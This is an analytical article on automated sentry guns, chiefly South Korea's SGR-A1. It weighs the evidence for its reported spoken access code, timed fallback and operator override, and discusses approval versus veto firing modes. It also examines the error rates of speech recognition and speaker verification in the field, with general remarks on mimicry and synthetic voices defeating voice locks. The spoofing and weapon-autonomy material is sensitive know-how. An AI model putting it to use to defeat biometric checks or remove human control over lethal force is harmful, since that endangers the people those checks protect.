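# Voice codes, timed fallbacks and operator override as safeguards in automated weapons

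## The sentry gun that asks for a password

A sentry gun is a fixed gun that uses sensors to aim itself and guards an area, such as a stretch of border or the edge of a military base. South Korea and Israel have both placed such guns near hostile frontiers since the 2000s. According to many descriptions, the best-known model, South Korea's SGR-A1, demands a spoken code from anyone who approaches, waits, and then sounds an alarm, fires rubber bullets or fires live rounds, with a human operator able to intervene. In principle, each of those steps guards against shooting the wrong person. How much of the sequence was ever built into the hardware is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

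The sequence copies an old military routine called the challenge, in which a sentry orders anyone approaching to halt and identify themselves. Usually the sentry speaks one word and the newcomer has to reply with another, the password. Commanders choose the pair in advance and change it often, so that an enemy who overhears it gets little use out of it. A machine that can issue the challenge can't necessarily do the other things a human sentry does, such as noticing a uniform or a limp, repeating the question to someone who seems deaf or frightened, and calling a superior before doing anything irreversible.

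Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report from California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, imagined robots that would take over routine guard duties, including asking "Who goes there?" The robots would check identity with cameras, microphones, bar-code readers and perhaps fingerprint readers, and would carry weapons that could disable or kill someone who refused to stop. They asked under what conditions anyone would authorise such force, and what would happen if a robot mistook one person for another. They considered these questions hard even for a task as simple as guarding a gate.

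A gun of this kind is an automated weapon, which detects and tracks targets by machine and may also fire without a separate human command for each target. In approval mode, it fires only after a human approves, which military writers call having a "human in the loop". In veto mode, it fires unless a human stops it, and the human is "on the loop". *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, describes the first kind of system as one that alerts an operator and waits for a command, and the second as one that selects and engages targets while a nearby operator can switch it off. If the operator is asleep or busy with another screen, the gun holds its fire in approval mode but can shoot in veto mode. An operator override is any human command that replaces the weapon's own decision to fire or hold fire.

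### The reported sequence

Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's maker of surveillance and defence equipment, developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University. They built it for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long between North and South Korea. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *DMZ 돌아다니는 '살인병기'... 미 언론 질문에 침묵한 한국* that government investment began in 2003 and a prototype followed in 2006. The sources also use the name SGR-1, sometimes for the same gun and sometimes for what looks like a later commercial version.

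The gun's cameras first scan the ground, and pattern-recognition software sorts humans from animals and other objects. Published figures for its detection range differ. DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a web page for American veterans of the zone, quotes an unnamed profile of the gun that gives four kilometres by day and two by night. Velez-Green gives two miles and one mile, while Tom's Hardware, in *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, gives 500 metres for the colour camera. Some of the difference may come from confusing the distance at which a camera registers something with the distance at which software can identify it as a person, but that is a guess.

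The software then presumes that the person is hostile because, according to Lin and colleagues, anyone who enters the DMZ counts as an enemy and there is no need to tell friend from foe. Velez-Green likewise writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. He thinks this is reasonable because the fortifications keep civilians out and most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. For OhmyNews, the danger lies more in this crude rule than in any sophistication in the machine.

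The presumption is not true of everyone who enters the DMZ. On 21 September 2026 a mine explosion there wounded three South Korean soldiers who had been clearing a route for a joint inspection with the United Nations Command, as UA.News reported in *Південна Корея планує створити бригади охорони кордону*, drawing on the Korea Herald. Refugees sometimes cross on foot. An enemy soldier may also want to surrender, and the developers evidently considered this. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the gun in a test with a surrendering soldier, and Velez-Green writes that the gun can recognise the motions of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising hands. Neither source gives a success rate.

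In the version that DMZ War quotes, the gun then uses voice recognition to identify people who approach, and an intruder must give the access code by the time he is ten metres away. Another widely copied version sets a short time limit instead. A weapon's timed fallback is the action it takes when no valid answer arrives in time. The accounts in circulation do not give the number of seconds, the language of the challenge or the number of attempts allowed. The ten-metre limit is rather odd, because Velez-Green puts the gun's reach at 800 metres. The weapon would have to hold its fire over almost the whole approach and then respond when a running man was a couple of seconds away.

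If no code comes, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its Daewoo K3, a 5.56-millimetre light machine gun. DMZ War's source presents these as alternatives, and it is unclear who or what picks among them. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* puts them in order, with alarms first, then rubber rounds, then live ones. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* describes the rubber bullets as a warning. A confused soldier would get two more chances to identify himself if the gun followed SlashGear's order, but might get none if it could start with live fire.

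Most descriptions put operator override last, although a human could presumably step in at any point. The evidence for this safeguard is stronger, because the maker itself describes a human at the controls. *SGR series*, an undated Samsung Techwin sales brochure, describes the weapon as an optional module for remote operation, which the operator uses to hold intruders down while a strike team is on its way.

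The presumption that everyone is an enemy conflicts with the access code, which exists to tell friends from enemies. The code may have been meant for other sites, since Samsung Techwin also offered the series for airports, power plants and ordnance depots, where staff come and go all day. It may have been meant for South Korean patrols returning to a guard post, or one of the two claims may be wrong. The published descriptions don't show which explanation is correct.

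### Two uses of codes

A code can serve two purposes with a sentry gun, and retellings of the SGR-A1 tend to confuse them. It can let an approaching person prove who they are, which changes how the gun treats that person but leaves it live for everyone else. Or it can let an operator prove they are authorized to unlock the gun, change its mode or shut it down.

In SlashGear's account, the gun has a speaker and a microphone so that friendly soldiers can deactivate it as they approach. This shows how easily a password for identifying soldiers can become one for disabling the weapon. A soldier who speaks it switches off part of the border defence, and anyone else who learned it could presumably do the same.

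The consequences of errors also differ. A false rejection occurs when the system treats an authorised person as unauthorised. At the gate, this exposes one of the army's own people to the timed fallback. At the control desk, it leaves an operator unable to fire, or unable to stop the gun if the stop command also needs the code. A false acceptance, the opposite error, lets one intruder past at the gate but gives an intruder control of the gun at the desk. Judging the safeguard therefore requires knowing who has to give the password, since an error rate that a designer might tolerate in one use could be quite unacceptable in the other.

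Samsung's own statements point mostly to a safeguard on the operator's side. According to a 2007 Popular Science article quoted by Velez-Green, the company insisted that a person "must engage a key" before pressing the fire button. Such a key authorises the operator but does nothing for the person facing the gun.

### Where the spoken code comes from

The earliest official statement that can be found dates from September 2006. *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (Farivar, 2006) quoted Lee Jae-Hoon, then South Korea's deputy minister of commerce, industry and energy, who had told Agence France-Presse that the robot had "surveillance, tracking, firing, and voice recognition systems built into a single unit". Lee did not mention a code, a challenge or a deadline. In July 2010, a defence ministry spokesman listed the same four functions almost word for word but declined to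 give details, according to *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (Agence France-Presse, 2010).

The term "voice recognition" does come from the government, but it has several meanings. It can mean speech recognition, which identifies the words someone said, or speaker verification, which decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. It could also refer to spoken commands from the gun's own crew. A password check is one possible reading, but nothing in either official statement shows that it is the intended one.

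The list of responses appears a few months after Lee's remark. In February 2007, Trend Hunter's *Samsung's Sentry Robot Kicks Ass* mentioned an alarm and "(rubber) bullets" as things the gun could do when something was wrong. Trend Hunter is a consumer-trends site with no special access, so the article is useful for little beyond dating the claim. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) appeared the next month in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its abstract covers the low-light camera, the software that distinguishes humans from animals, and the machine gun, but does not mention voice or codes. The leader of Samsung's team spoke to the institute that year, so if an engineer ever described the code to a reporter, it was most likely in the interview for this article.

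Also in March 2007, The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same machine. It found no indication from Samsung of any option to warn before opening fire, and noted a "seeming lack of speakers or mikes", without which the gun could not issue a challenge or hear a reply. The article is facetious, and the remark is inferred from what Samsung had published, not from an inspection of the gun. *South Korea develops machine gun sentry robot*, an early post on a robotics hobbyists' site, says the gun has a speaker for warning intruders. One of the two reports must be wrong about the speaker, unless they describe different configurations.

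The later sales material supports the hobbyists' account of the loudspeaker but none of the accounts of the code. Samsung Techwin's brochure describes an acoustic device for "vocal communication with subjects", which lets staff give warnings and information from a distance and can also sound a very loud alarm. *Samsung Techwin's latest*, an IFSEC Global security-trade article that quotes the company's sales literature, describes a tone strong enough to make intruders nauseous, and guns with real or rubber bullets. Both texts describe a human talking to an intruder through a loudspeaker, which a few retellings could plausibly have turned into a talking gun. Neither text mentions voice recognition or an access code. This omission is decent evidence that the product Samsung was selling at the time had neither, but it is weaker evidence about the 2006 prototype, which may have had features that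 the company later dropped or chose not to advertise.

Accounts of the gun also often cite the defence-reference site GlobalSecurity. SlashGear cites it for Samsung Techwin's claim that the gun would replace guards worn down by bad weather and fatigue, but that claim doesn't show where the code came from. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, a subscription profile, does mention a "proper access code", but in a sentence that appears word for word in other online reference entries. These entries therefore count as a single, unnamed source.

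The spoken access code cannot be traced to Samsung Techwin or to a South Korean ministry. It may still be real, since an engineer might have demonstrated it once to a visiting journalist, and the project was secretive enough that the documents could have remained unpublished. But anyone who cites the SGR-A1 as a working example of a gun that checks passwords is relying on a description whose author is unknown.

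### Who decides to fire

The sources on whether the gun can fire autonomously are better, but they directly contradict one another. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Samsung's insistence on the operator's key dates from the same year. In 2008, however, Lin and colleagues wrote that either a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in fully automatic mode. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 the company still said that a human in a remote bunker must make the decision, as TribLive reported in *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*.

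Velez-Green reads Yoo's sentence as an admission, arguing that if the decision *should* rest with a human, the robot must be able to make it. This reading seems to depend heavily on one word. An engineer who says that a human should decide may mean that the robot has a capability it doesn't use, or he may just be stating the principle behind his design.

He also lists others who say the gun has an autonomous function, among them the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the International Review of the Red Cross, the BBC and NBC. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent these sources are, and journalists and academics who write about a secretive project tend to draw on the same few texts. Lin and colleagues, for example, give no source for their sentence, which comes at the end of a one-paragraph description in a general survey of military robots.

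Velez-Green accepts that the reports conflict and that outsiders cannot be sure which are right. But he argues that neither Samsung Techwin nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous function if it existed, and he cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, on the bad press South Korea had already received. This is a fair reason to discount their denials, but it is no reason to believe that the gun can fire by itself, since a company whose gun could not do so would have issued the same statements.

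Human Rights Watch's 2012 caption calls the SGR-1 a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon, but says the gun fires "if a human grants the command", which describes approval mode. The caption is useful evidence because Human Rights Watch had good reason to emphasize the gun's most alarming features. Velez-Green names it among the groups that fear such weapons will make war more likely.

Much of the disagreement may come from treating a setting as a fixed property of the gun. OhmyNews, relying on 2007 press reports, writes that the robot had both a manual and an automatic mode, and that the army may have used only the manual one. TribLive mentions experts who thought an operator could alter the robot to make its own decisions to kill. If the two modes differ only in configuration, Samsung could truthfully say that the gun as delivered needs a human, and Lin and colleagues could be right that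 it can fire without one. The public evidence better supports the view that South Korea has operated the gun in approval mode, but it is still unclear whether the hardware could also run in veto mode.

South Korea might well want that second mode, although this is not evidence that the mode exists. Velez-Green argues that several simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm operators who each watch a number of guns, and that even a split second's wait for permission can let a sniper escape. He therefore thinks a gun in veto mode would deter North Korea better. He concedes that the operator would probably be too late to save the first people the gun wrongly fired on, and could only shut it down afterwards.

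### Trials, and the gun's status in 2026

Farivar reported that in 2006 the government expected to buy 1,000 robots at $200,000 each for the northern border, the coasts and military airfields. According to *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), from the military news site StrategyPage, South Korea halted its plans after a year-long trial that ended in autumn 2007, because the sensors were neither sensitive nor reliable enough to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. StrategyPage is not an especially strong source. If the report is right, however, the system failed at detection, the first step in the sequence, and every later safeguard depends on it.

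The trial that made the gun famous began in June 2010, when the army installed a unit costing 400 million won (about $330,000) at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. Agence France-Presse reported these details, citing the Yonhap news agency, and a defence ministry spokesman confirmed to AFP that the military was testing such robots. But according to OhmyNews, the ministry's spokesman declined to comment when the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes asked that year, and referred the paper to Samsung Techwin. The unit carried a machine gun and a 40-millimetre automatic grenade launcher, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), and the army intended to put more of them at guard posts along the whole DMZ if the trial succeeded.

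No published result of that trial has come to light. In 2013 TribLive still described deployment as a plan, which suggests the guns did not yet line the border. Two years later, Velez-Green cited reports that multiple units were operational. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) reports that unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns were installed sixteen years earlier, but does not establish what became of them. As of October 2026, there is no firm public information on whether any SGR-A1 is still on guard, or in which mode.

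The plans South Korea has made public concern surveillance. UA.News reports that the defence ministry wants to cut the number of border guards from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, and that the army plans to finish upgrading its front-line surveillance by 2028 and to have an AI-based system for managing border operations by 2033. Spider's Web, in *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026), describes software that classifies what the sensors detect and warns operators, who keep the important decisions. It also warns that such systems can mistake animals for people and perform worse in rain and fog. After the September mine explosion, the army chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, called for robots and drones to take over dangerous missions inside the zone. The Korea Times reported in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026) that he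 and the American commander in Korea agreed the machines would need thorough testing first. Kim said he worried that one might stray across the line between the two Koreas.

### Sentry Tech and the Super aEgis II

Discussions of automated sentries often mention two other guns alongside the SGR-A1. One is Israel's Sentry Tech, a line of unmanned armoured towers, each about five metres tall, that form part of the fence and sensor network along the 51-kilometre border with Gaza. StrategyPage (2010) dates their development to around 2004. Sentry Tech is generally understood to be fired remotely by a soldier in a control room, and no well-attested account describes it as having a spoken code.

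The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DoDAAM, is a heavier turret than the SGR-A1 and carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun or a 40-millimetre grenade launcher. According to StrategyPage (2011), its cameras can pick out a man-sized target at 3,000 metres by day and 2,200 metres at night. The same article reports that human operators control whether the turret can fire, which again means approval mode, and that South Korea was installing the turrets along the DMZ. DoDAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, was more tentative when he spoke to Reuters. In the remarks that DMZ War reproduces, he talks about what would follow if robots could take over the soldiers' guarding work there, which suggests that the turrets were not yet in use on the border.

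Popular accounts say the Super aEgis II also has a loudspeaker that warns intruders and a password that the operator must enter before the gun will fire. Both are plausible, but they should count as reported features until a manual or a test record confirms them. The password, if it exists, is for the operator, so an intruder who heard the warning could turn back or put up his hands but would have no password to give.

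## Checking a spoken code and the speaker's voice

A gun that challenged people the way the SGR-A1 supposedly does could use speech recognition to check the words of a reply, speaker verification to check the voice, or both.

A correct word shows that the speaker knows the code, but a thief or an eavesdropper may know it too. A matching voice suggests who is speaking, with some chance of error. Neither test shows what the person intends. A soldier who has decided to shoot his own officers would pass both, as would a captured soldier being forced towards the gate at gunpoint, while an enemy deserter who only wants to surrender would fail both.

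Researchers mostly test this software on dictation, telephone calls, office meetings and simulated rooms. Their figures are indirect evidence of how well it would work on a gun in the field, where conditions will usually be harder.

### From sound to words

*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) describes how household devices such as the Amazon Echo recognise speech. A gun would need much the same steps. Several microphones pick up the sound, and differences between their signals show roughly where it came from, so the device can focus on that direction. Software then subtracts echo and background noise. It cuts what remains into short slices and reduces each slice to a few numbers that describe how its energy is spread across frequencies, on a scale that approximates human hearing. A statistical model trained on recorded speech turns this sequence of numbers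 into the most probable words.

A code check can fail because of a trivial mismatch between the recogniser's text and the stored code. If the recogniser writes "7" where the stored code has "seven", the soldier fails the check even though the software identified every sound correctly. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate class of error in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, which tests eleven recognisers. They work for a company that sells dictation software, whose users have to correct such errors by hand. A gun's designer could avoid the problem by converting both texts to one format before comparing them.

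A spoken code can also be lost before recognition begins. Many systems use a voice activity detector, a small program that checks whether a sound contains speech and can discard whatever it classifies as silence. When Mansoor and colleagues put such a detector in front of Whisper, a widely used open recogniser, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A patrol returning at night has good reason to whisper, and if the detector discards its reply, the gun's timed fallback runs as though nobody had spoken.

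These percentages are word error rates, the standard measure in the field. To compute one, researchers line up the transcript with what the person really said and count the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I). They divide the total by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said.

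A word error rate is only a rough guide to how often a code check would fail. Checking a code is easier than transcribing a conversation, since the software only has to test whether a sound matches one expected phrase. But every word of the code has to be right. If each word has an independent chance *w* of going wrong, a code of *k* words fails with probability 1 − (1 − *w*)^*k*. At 10% per word, a three-word code fails 27% of the time. So if a commander lengthens the code to make it harder to guess, the check will also reject his own soldiers more often.

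### From a voice to a score

Speaker verification starts with enrolment, in which each authorised person records a sample of speech. A neural network converts the sample into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers have trained it on recordings of many other people so that two recordings of the same person produce similar embeddings. For *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) trained one of their networks on about 111,000 speakers from YouTube videos.

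When someone speaks at the gate, the network converts the speech into a second list, and the software computes how similar the two lists are. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the person if the score is above a threshold.

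Developers can also test the phrase and the voice together, which is about the closest laboratory counterpart to a soldier giving a password in his own voice. *The SVASR System for Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) AAIC Challenge 2024* (2024) reports on a challenge of this type, built on recordings of ten fixed phrases, five in Persian and five in English. It mentions trials in which the right person says the wrong phrase, which a system has to reject just as it rejects other speakers.

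Most of these tests compare a voice with that of one named person, but a gun at a gate has no name to check the voice against. If it compares the voice with every enrolled soldier's, each comparison is another chance for a stranger to be accepted by mistake. With a 1% chance of a false match per comparison and 50 enrolled soldiers, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, assuming the comparisons are independent. To avoid this, the soldier would have to give a name or number first, or the designer would have to set a much stricter threshold, which would reject more friendly soldiers.

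### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how costly each error is and how many of the people who approach are friends. Suppose the software computes a score *s*. Accepting the person costs C_FA if they turn out to be a stranger, and rejecting them costs C_FR if they turn out to be a friend. The expected cost of accepting is therefore C_FA × P(stranger | *s*), and the expected cost of rejecting is C_FR × P(friend | *s*). The system should accept whenever accepting has the lower expected cost. If π is the share of friends among everyone who approaches, Bayes' rule turns that condition into:

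P(*s* | friend) / P(*s* | stranger) > [C_FA × (1 − π)] / [C_FR × π]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for a friend than for a stranger, and the right side does not depend on the voice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) applies the same rule in the speaker recognition evaluations it has run since 1996. Its audio tests weight both errors equally and assume that the wanted person is present in 1% or 0.5% of trials, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99 or 199. Such a strict threshold suits searching a large set of recordings for one voice.

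If instead 99% of those who approach the gate are friends, and both errors are equally bad, the ratio only has to exceed 1/99. If the commander considers admitting an intruder ten times as bad as rejecting a friend, the threshold rises to 10/99, or about 0.1. The gun should still accept a voice whose score is almost ten times as probable for a stranger as for a friend, because strangers are so rare in this example.

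Engineers can't settle these inputs by themselves. A false rejection does little harm if the soldier then waits for a sergeant, but enormous harm if the gun opens fire, so a threshold chosen for an alarm is wrong for live rounds. The share of friends, π, also changes, and may fall sharply within minutes during an attack. The SGR-A1 reportedly treats everyone in the zone as an enemy, which sets π to zero. The right side of the inequality then becomes infinite, and no reply could be good enough.

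Researchers usually publish a different number, the equal error rate. *Layer-aware TDNN* (2024) defines the two rates behind it. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor trials that score above the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine trials that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections, and the equal error rate is their shared value when the two rates are equal. It is useful for ranking systems because it requires no assumptions about how serious each error is or how many speakers are impostors. For the same reason, no weapon should use the threshold that produces it. A system with an equal error rate of 5%, running at that threshold, would reject one friendly speaker in twenty, whether rejection meant a delay or being shot.

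Even a team that has chosen its costs carefully can miss the threshold it wanted. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues found this after entering the 2024 NIST evaluation, as they report in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*. NIST scales its cost measure so that a system that ignored the audio and always gave the same answer would score 1. One of the team's best systems had a cost of 0.395 when they calibrated it on voices held back from its final adjustment. When they calibrated it on voices it had already adapted to, the cost was 1.04, slightly worse than ignoring the audio. With the ideal threshold, chosen afterwards, the cost would have been about 0.38 in both cases, so the system could still tell people apart almost as well as before, and the misplaced threshold caused the damage. The developers of a gun would face the same risk if they set its threshold with recordings from one site and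 installed it at another.

### Why most of the people who fail can be friends

Even if a check has low error rates, most of the people who fail it can be friends when intruders are rare. Suppose 990 friends and 10 intruders approach a gate, and the check falsely rejects 2% of friends and falsely accepts 1% of intruders. On average, about 20 friends and 10 intruders will fail. If the gun fired at everyone who failed, two-thirds of the people it fired at would be friends.

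The same check gives very different results when the mix of people changes:

| People who approach | Friends who fail | Intruders who fail | Friends as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 friends, 1 intruder | 20.0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 990 friends, 10 intruders | 19.8 | 9.9 | 67% |
| 900 friends, 100 intruders | 18.0 | 99.0 | 15% |
| 500 friends, 500 intruders | 10.0 | 495.0 | 2% |

A maker could truthfully advertise 98% and 99% accuracy for every row. The last column matters to a soldier in front of the gun, and nobody can calculate that figure without knowing who uses the gate.

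Letting people try again seems a simple remedy. If the two attempts were independent, a friend would fail both with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Only about 0.4 of the 990 friends would then fail, against 9.8 of the 10 intruders, and friends would make up about 4% of failures. A second attempt would also raise an intruder's chance of getting through from 1% to almost 2%.

But the attempts are not independent if the cause of the first error is still there. The wind is still blowing into the microphone, and the soldier has the same cold and accent. Suppose that half of the 2% comes from friends whom the system will reject every time under the present conditions, and the other half is due to chance. About 10 friends then fail twice, as do about 10 intruders. The second attempt has reduced the friends' share of failures from two-thirds to about half, far short of the 4% expected if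 the attempts were independent. Reducing it further requires a change between attempts, such as having the person come closer or a human operator listen.

### Distance and noise

Sound in open air spreads over a growing sphere. At ten times the distance, the sphere has a hundred times the surface area, so a microphone receives a hundredth of the energy. That is a loss of 10 × log10(100), or 20 decibels. Conversation measures roughly 60 decibels at one metre, which leaves 40 at ten metres and 20 at a hundred. A shout might start 25 decibels higher, but at 800 metres, the reach that Velez-Green gives for the SGR-A1, it would lose 58 decibels and arrive at about 27. Wind and soft ground can weaken it further. A directional microphone recovers some of the loss if it points at the speaker.

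The loudness of speech affects the recogniser only relative to the noise around it. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using the same words and speakers throughout. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in an echo-free chamber, then used acoustic simulation to place the recordings in 14 furnished rooms, at distances of up to 13.8 metres. They grouped the results by the level of the speech relative to the noise. The table gives their averages for the 15 leading recognisers. The last column applies the formula for a three-word code and is probably pessimistic, since a code check is easier than free transcription.

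| Condition | Speech above noise | Mean word error rate | Range across recognisers | Failure of a three-word code (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone | no added noise | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% | 13% |
| Distant, little noise | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% | 27% |
| Distant, moderate noise | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% | 50% |
| Distant, heavy noise | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% | 80% |

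Error rates rose by one to three percentage points on average when speakers moved. Near the microphone, the recognisers all had error rates of 4 or 5%, but in heavy noise the worst had twice the error rate of the best. A buyer who compared advertised error rates for clean speech would not see that difference.

Saini and colleagues simulated a microphone whose own noise was 35 to 40 decibels. By the distance rule, ordinary speech from ten metres away in open air arrives at about 40 decibels, at most 5 above that noise, even without wind or engines. That puts it in the bottom row of the table. Open ground has less echo than a room, which should help somewhat. The low speech level may also explain why some descriptions of the SGR-A1 give a ten-metre limit, since an ordinary voice is hard to pick up clearly from farther away, but this is a guess.

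Speech recognition is much more accurate at conversational range. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports a laboratory pilot in which one user spoke to a small robot from about a metre away. The system got 6.7% of characters wrong in quiet conditions and 7.2% with loud background noise. A hand-held microphone did no better, at 7.9%. A pilot with one user is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the physics of sound. A code check would probably work best at a gatepost intercom, but a person standing there is already close enough for a human to deal with.

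Real conversations are harder still to transcribe. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, reviewed two rounds of the CHiME challenges, in which nine teams submitted 32 systems for transcribing dinner parties, interviews and meetings through distant microphones. On office meetings, the best systems had error rates of around 11%, and some had more than 50%. Much of the trouble came from people talking over one another. The same problem would arise if a patrol of six all shouted in response to a gun's challenge, though not if a lone soldier gave the password.

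Thirteen of the 15 speakers in *FFASR* were not native English speakers, so its low error rate on close-up speech shows that a modern recogniser can understand accented speech. But an annotator had first discarded 26% of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations, cut-off sentences or technical faults. A frightened soldier is likely to stumble over words, and a recogniser at the gate would have to handle the kinds of speech errors that the benchmark excluded.

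### Whispers, accents and one-second replies

How loudly and in which language a person speaks can matter more than the recogniser's overall score. In the dictation tests, Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's only to 8.8%. Most of Zoom's errors were missing words. Those recordings came from a single speaker, but Mansoor and colleagues found a similar split across 107 speakers in a public collection. Four systems left out between 7% and 31% of whispered words, and six left out under 2%.

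They also joined clips in two languages. When they set the software to expect only English, three systems lost the other language in 86 to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to 33 to 46%. In the DMZ, Korean soldiers on patrol work with a United Nations Command, so a gun set to one language could easily receive a reply in another.

Speaker verification has its own weak points, which its best-known scores do not show. A recent system reached an equal error rate of 0.14% on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of speech from online videos. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a released system of the same type under eleven groups of conditions, such as distance, noise, accent and ageing. That system's average equal error rate was 9.96%, and it was the best of the 18 systems tested. The test contained 9.15 million comparisons, so chance does not explain the gap.

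Accent and dialect were among the hardest conditions, with a mean equal error rate of 24.76% across the 18 systems. Even the strongest systems had error rates of 20 to 22%. Mean rates for distance, a change of microphone and overlapping voices were between about 15% and 18%. Shangguan and colleagues warn that the conditions overlap in the underlying recordings, so the whole error cannot be attributed to accent alone. This caveat offers little reassurance for a gun, because a soldier with a regional accent may also be far away and out of breath.

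Passwords are short, which is a serious problem for voice matching. With half a second of speech, the systems had mean equal error rates of 36.1% on a Chinese collection and 31.2% on VoxCeleb. With three seconds, the rates fell to 15.6% and 4.7%. A single code word lasts perhaps half a second to a second, so it can show that the speaker knows the word but provides very little evidence about whose voice it is. A full sentence would help the voice check, but the speech recogniser would be more likely to make a mistake because it would have more words to identify.

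The effect of shouting is less clear. *OpenSVBench* includes a speaking-style group that covers emotional speech, whispers and Lombard speech, the louder speech people produce in noise. The mean error for this group was lower than for accent, distance or short replies. But Lombard speech is milder than the shout of someone who thinks a machine gun is about to fire, and the researchers caution that their easier groups are not solved problems.

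The NIST evaluations are a more demanding test from outside the usual video collections. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. The organisers used telephone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English, with 5 to 60 seconds of speech to test. Barahona and colleagues ran a publicly released design that had an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb and 8.06% on the NIST material. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team did better by combining five systems, reaching 3.60% with unrestricted training data and 5.96% with the data NIST supplied.

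These are good results on difficult material, but they required several times more speech than a password contains. Errors also rose when the enrolment recording came from a telephone and the test recording from a video, or the reverse. An army that enrolled its soldiers at a desk and tested them through a microphone on a gun would create a similar mismatch. The invented 2% and 1% in the gate example therefore look optimistic for voice matching in the field.

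### Recorded and synthetic voices

All of these acceptance rates are for strangers speaking in their own voices. An intruder who plays a recording of an authorised person, or imitates one, may do much better. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, found that mimicry alone could get past a phone's voice lock within five attempts, even when the mimic and the owner were of different sexes. That lock is now old, but software that generates speech in a particular person's voice has since greatly reduced the skill an impostor needs.

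Researchers therefore build detectors for fake speech and test them in public contests. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth contest in a series that began with more controlled speech data. The organisers collected speech from far more people than before, in varied acoustic conditions, and outside contributors tried their fakes on stand-in detectors before supplying them. For the first time, the contest included adversarial attacks, which alter a sound to mislead the software. The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the contestants' detectors did substantially better.

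It is unclear how well such detectors would work at a gate. A fake would reach the microphone through a loudspeaker and several metres of air, and the noise that hides words may also hide the traces that reveal a fake. The error rate of speaker verification rose from 0.14% to about 10% when researchers varied the conditions. Fake detection may well lose accuracy in a similar way, although this is an inference from a related task. A detector also adds a false rejection whenever it labels a live soldier's voice as a recording.

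If the soldier must repeat a different, unpredictable sentence each time, an old recording of the password is useless. But the soldier must then hear and repeat an unfamiliar sentence under pressure, and a loyal soldier who is deaf or foreign may fail. The defence is also only partial, because software that can produce a new sentence in a stolen voice on demand defeats it.

A second factor is stronger because it gives the system evidence that doesn't come from the sound. Feng and colleagues built a small vibration sensor into glasses, earphones and a necklace. The sensor picks up the wearer's speech through the body, and software compares it with what the microphone receives, so a voice from a loudspeaker doesn't match. In a trial with 18 people and 30 commands, the system recognised more than 97% of genuine commands and wrongly accepted fewer than 0.1% of others, with an average delay of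 300 milliseconds. The wearers were near their own phones, so a gun would need a radio link to the sensor. An enemy who captured a soldier's necklace could also wear it.

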